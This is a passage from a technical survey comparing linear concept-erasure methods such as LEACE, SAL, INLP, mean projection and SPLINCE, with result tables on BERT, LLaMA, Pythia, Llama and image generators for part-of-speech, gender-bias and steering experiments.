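SAL lowered the frozen classifier's accuracy by three points, and LEACE lowered it by a quarter of a point. After refitting, all the accuracies were within 0.2 points of one another, even though the refit used a penalty.

Refitting the classifier can bring back bias along with accuracy. In a similar test by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This can happen because guardedness equalizes the average vectors of men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women within the same profession.

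### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

The largest differences between projections appear when researchers edit many layers of a frozen model. Belrose and colleagues did this by erasing part of speech layer by layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They tested it on two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, using about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and about 4.2 million more to test the models.

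The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte (lower is better). This is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using a model's predictions.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
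| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

LEACE raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 1.04 bits, and SAL raised it by 2.55 bits. After SAL, every model did worse than a baseline that predicts tokens only from their frequency. Belrose and colleagues conclude that if they had used SAL alone, they would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

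The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the oblique projection, because the version of SAL tested also lacked the constant b, which meant it removed part of the overall mean at every layer. Running SAL with that constant would separate the two causes.

LEACE's figures probably include some collateral damage too. It left three of the four Pythia models worse than the word-frequency baseline, which a model can match without any information about part of speech. The control with random directions can't rule this out, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the edit. LLaMA 7B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so 17 random directions account for about 0.4% of the variance on average, while the directions that separate parts of speech may account for much more.

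### Amnesic probing with three erasers

Scrubbing is impractical with INLP, which removes so many dimensions that editing several layers reduces the output to gibberish. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues designed for INLP, therefore edits one layer at a time. When Belrose and colleagues repeated it on BERT, the conclusion about where the model uses part of speech depended on the eraser. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

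Dobrzeniecka and colleagues extended the comparison to mean projection. They erased grammatical relations and fine and coarse part-of-speech tags from BERT's vectors. They then tested BERT on predicting words that were visible in its input, which it normally does with 94.12% accuracy. For each eraser, they ran a control that removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows the accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far BERT's predicted probabilities moved:

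| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (7.97) | 14.60 (6.08) | 72.95 (1.99) |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67 (8.98) | 4.86 (8.90) | 90.21 (0.47) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (0.89) | 65.39 (1.63) | 86.87 (0.49) |
| Random control for mean projection | 93.98 (0.28) | 93.85 (0.02) | 94.05 (0.00) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (0.34) | 70.96 (1.06) | 90.18 (0.19) |
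| Random control for LEACE | 93.71 (0.02) | 94.01 (0.02) | 93.95 (0.00) |

Mean projection and LEACE did far more damage than their random controls for all three properties, which is evidence that BERT uses them. INLP did less damage than its control for two of the three, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that its results can't establish a causal link for those two.

But that control was probably too harsh. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 779 directions, compared with 41 for mean projection and LEACE. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so INLP's directions must have overlapped, and the rank of the vectors fell by only 629. In contrast, 779 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the control should have deleted everything. The accuracies fit this explanation. In a second experiment, where BERT had to predict masked words, a control with 900 random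 directions also gave exactly 4.67%, as one would expect if BERT were predicting the same word every time. Removing 629 random directions would have been a fairer test. In the original 2021 experiments, INLP did more damage than its control for both properties. INLP's result is still hard to interpret, since the hundreds of dimensions it removed could have contained anything.

Another control gave the correct labels back to the model. If erasure had removed only the target property, this should restore the lost accuracy:

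| Method | Grammatical relations (%) | Fine tags (%) | Coarse tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

The results for mean projection and LEACE are within 0.2 points of each other, which the equivalence theorem may explain. The model needs new weights to use the added labels, so this control probably involved retraining a linear layer, and retraining can cancel the difference between two projections with the same kernel. If so, the control can distinguish INLP from the other two methods but can't show whether mean projection or LEACE did more damage to the frozen model.

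Dobrzeniecka and colleagues judge mean projection and LEACE to be "highly comparable". They recommend starting with mean projection because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts. This is reasonable for deciding whether BERT uses a property at all, because both methods passed the controls and, under both, fine tags mattered most and coarse tags least.

Mean projection is less suitable for measuring how much BERT uses a property. When grammatical relations were erased, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. For coarse tags, it fell by 7.3 and 3.9 points. A new probe identified 14.33% of the relations after either method, so mean projection didn't remove more grammatical information. The additional loss must come from where it put the vectors. As in the scrubbing experiment, part of that loss may be due to a missing constant b rather than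 to the projection being orthogonal.

LEACE also reduced accuracy less than mean projection in all three comparisons with masked words. Accuracy started at 56.98%, and erasing grammatical relations lowered it to 48.20% with LEACE and 44.61% with mean projection. Each result comes from a single run, but LEACE did better in all six comparisons.

The choice matters much less when the task makes little use of the erased concept. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) studies models that match images with captions in many languages. LEACE reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the language from at least 99% to chance but changed image-to-text retrieval by at most 1.5 percentage points, about as much as removing 12 random directions. INLP, which removed up to 128 directions, also changed retrieval for low-resource languages by at most 1.5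 points.

### Keeping a task instead of minimizing the edit

LEACE's small edit is most likely to damage a task when the task and the concept are strongly correlated, because their directions in the representation then tend to be similar. SPLINCE makes a larger edit to avoid this. (Holstege and colleagues use this name in the published paper, and an earlier version calls the method SPLICE.)

Let Y be the task label and Σ_XY its cross-covariance with X. SPLINCE makes the smallest edit that satisfies two constraints:

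PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The first gives it the same kernel as LEACE and mean projection. The second puts the columns of Σ_XY in its range, so the edited vectors have exactly the same covariance with the task label as before. The solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

W is the whitening matrix. The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the space orthogonal to WΣ_XZ. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by WΣ_XY and the directions orthogonal to both WΣ_XZ and WΣ_XY. The factor between W⁺ and W is a projection that is usually oblique even in whitened coordinates. If U and V span the same space, this projection is orthogonal in whitened coordinates, and SPLINCE reduces to LEACE. No solution exists if WΣ_XZ and WΣ_XY share a direction.

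When both labels are binary, the formula simplifies. Write τ for Σ_XY and t = Σ⁻¹τ for the task's probe vector. Then

P = I − δvᵀ/(vᵀδ), with v = w − t(wᵀτ)/(tᵀτ).

LEACE measures the concept by the score wᵀX. SPLINCE uses only the part of that score that is uncorrelated with the task's score, tᵀX. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, vᵀX has a correlation of √(1−ρ²) with wᵀX, so

SPLINCE edit = LEACE edit/(1−ρ²).

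The edit is 1.3 times as large at ρ = 0.5 and 5.3 times as large at ρ = 0.9.

#### Why preserved covariance can mean an exaggerated feature

Suppose the task in the running example is to predict X2, so that Σ_XY = (1, 2). The only projection that deletes (0, 1) and keeps (1, 2) sends (x1, x2) to (x1, 2x1). A frozen predictor that reads off the second coordinate then gives these results:

| Eraser | Output | Covariance with X2 | Mean squared error |
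|---|---|---|---|
| None | X2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean projection | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | X1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPLINCE | 2X1 | 2 | 2 |

The original output was X1 + Z, and half of its covariance with the target came from Z. SPLINCE has to delete Z, so it doubles X1 to preserve the covariance, but this gives a larger squared error than LEACE. In general, no affine eraser gives a frozen least-squares predictor a lower squared error on the fitting data than LEACE, because LEACE changes every linear output as little as possible. SPLINCE instead preserves the average difference in score between the task's classes, which can matter more for a classifier with a fixed threshold. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better than LEACE.

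Their experiment with professors shows how much task covariance LEACE and SAL can lose. They varied how often being a professor coincided with being male in the training data, and measured the share of the squared length of Σ_XY that remained after erasure. When the two labels agreed for 90% of people (a correlation of 0.8), the share was 0.07 for LEACE and 0.001 for SAL, whereas SPLINCE keeps all of Σ_XY by design.

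This measure puts SAL at a disadvantage. An eraser that removes only δ turns τ into τ − cδ, and an orthogonal projection uses the c that makes the result shortest. Mean projection, which is the same as SAL here, therefore comes last or ties for last on every task. An orthogonal projection leaves a share equal to the squared sine of the angle between δ and τ, so the figure of 0.001 means the two directions were only about 2 degrees apart. To delete δ and leave τ unchanged, SPLINCE must have stretched some vectors about thirtyfold.

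When classifiers were refitted with a penalty and tested on people for whom gender and profession were unrelated, those using SPLINCE outperformed those using LEACE and SAL. The lead grew as gender and profession became more correlated in the training data, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. Classifiers also detected toxic comments better when SPLINCE was used to erase the language of the comment.

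Holstege and colleagues used SPLINCE to erase smiling from the pixels of CelebA face photographs while preserving the pixels' covariance with wearing glasses. The exaggeration was visible in the edited images, where SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

### Stereotyped and factual gender in Llama

Holstege and colleagues also tested SPLINCE on frozen language models. Given an opening such as "The plumber wanted that", the models had to choose between "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which measured how strongly stereotypes associate it with men and is high for "plumber". It also had a factual score, which measured how far the word itself indicates a man and is higher for "waiter" than for "waitress". They aimed to erase the stereotype score and keep the effect of the factual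 score.

They fitted the erasers on 219 professions and applied them after the model's last layer. On 101 other professions, they estimated how much the odds of "he" against "she" multiply when each score rises by one. A factor of 1 means no effect. Each cell gives the factor for stereotypes, then the factor for facts:

| Eraser | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.20 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
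| SAL | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.87 / 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three erasers removed the effect of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. SAL weakened the factual effect most in every model. SPLINCE left it strongest, but in both Llama 2 models it made the effect more than 50% stronger than it was originally. LEACE came closer to the original effect in those two models, while SPLINCE came closer in Llama 3.1.

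The overshoot probably has the same cause as the doubling of X1 in the running example. If stereotyped and factual gender are positively correlated in the fitting data, part of the covariance with the factual score comes from stereotypes. SPLINCE removes that part and strengthens the rest to compensate. The exaggeration becomes visible on the test professions because they were chosen so that the two scores were uncorrelated. It may be welcome in an application that should rely on facts, but it is a side effect in a causal experiment, which is supposed to change only the erased concept.

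Editing more layers can make the exaggeration much worse. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual factor rose from 15.71 to 78.17 with SPLINCE and to 26.12 with LEACE, but fell to 6.48 with SAL. With SPLINCE, the factor didn't rise steadily with the number of layers edited. It was 37.94 with three layers and 15.09 with five.

WinoBias asks which of two professions a pronoun refers to, in sentences that either match or contradict gender stereotypes. When applied only after the last layer, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than LEACE or SAL in two of the three Llama models. But Llama 2 7B became less accurate as SPLINCE was applied to more layers. The SPLINCE paper suggests that the cause may be the task label, which has 40 professions and therefore constrains many directions at once. It also describes failures in middle layers as a limitation of the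 method. A middle layer's covariance with the task label may be the wrong thing to preserve, because later layers may depend on other directions.

### Steering directions in generative models

Gaintseva and colleagues proved that the orthogonal projection common in activation steering matches LEACE when the activation vectors have mean zero and identity covariance. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so the practical question is how much LEACE improves on the orthogonal projection.

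Their main method, MidSteer, replaces one concept with another. For single concepts, let s₁ and s₂ be the cross-covariances of X with the source and target concepts, and let w₁ = Σ⁻¹s₁. The map is

A = I + (s₂ − s₁)w₁ᵀ/(w₁ᵀs₁).

Like LEACE, this method measures the source concept with a probe vector, but it also adds the target direction as it removes the source direction. When s₂ = 0, the method is the same as LEACE.

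An appendix of the paper compares LEACE with ordinary orthogonal steering for erasure. In language models, Gaintseva and colleagues edited the output of every self-attention layer, the part that combines information from different words. They multiplied the component that each method removes by a strength β, so that β = 1 is exact erasure. Another language model then scored the generated text from 0 to 10 for the presence of the erased concept and of five others. These are the results for erasing horses, with the scores for the other concepts averaged:

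| Model and strength | Orthogonal: horses | Orthogonal: others | LEACE: horses | LEACE: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, β = 1 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, β = 2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, β = 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, β = 1 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, β = 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, β = 3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |

At β = 1, neither method stopped the models from writing about horses, so linear guardedness at these points in the network didn't remove the concept from the output. At β = 3, LEACE nearly eliminated horses from Qwen's text and left the other concepts almost intact, whereas orthogonal steering damaged all of those other concepts.

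The stronger edits do not erase the concept in the sense of guardedness. With strength β, the covariance between the edited vectors and the label is (1 − β)Σ_XZ. This is zero at β = 1, but at β = 2 it has its original size with the opposite sign, and at β = 3 it is twice that size. A linear classifier could easily recover the label from such vectors. The models stop writing about horses because the edit pushes their activations far in the direction associated with the absence of horses.

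In image generators, exact erasure had a clearer effect. The next table gives results for SDXL at β = 1. The concept score measures how well the images match the erased concept, and the change in related images is their Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of how far they moved from the images of the unedited model:

| Erased concept | Score before | Score, orthogonal | Score, LEACE | Related concept | Change, orthogonal | Change, LEACE |
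|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 71.0 | 59.3 | 57.1 | Cow | 30.1 | 20.5 |
| Chihuahua | 75.9 | 54.6 | 55.0 | Dog | 58.2 | 35.2 |
| Snoopy | 74.3 | 55.8 | 56.7 | Mickey Mouse | 54.9 | 35.7 |

LEACE and orthogonal steering suppressed the concept about equally, but LEACE changed images of related concepts about a third less. It had no such advantage for distant concepts, and images of legislators changed slightly more under LEACE when the erased concept was horses or Snoopy. Orthogonal steering also differs from LEACE by omitting the constant b, so these results, like those for SAL, don't isolate the effect of the oblique angle.
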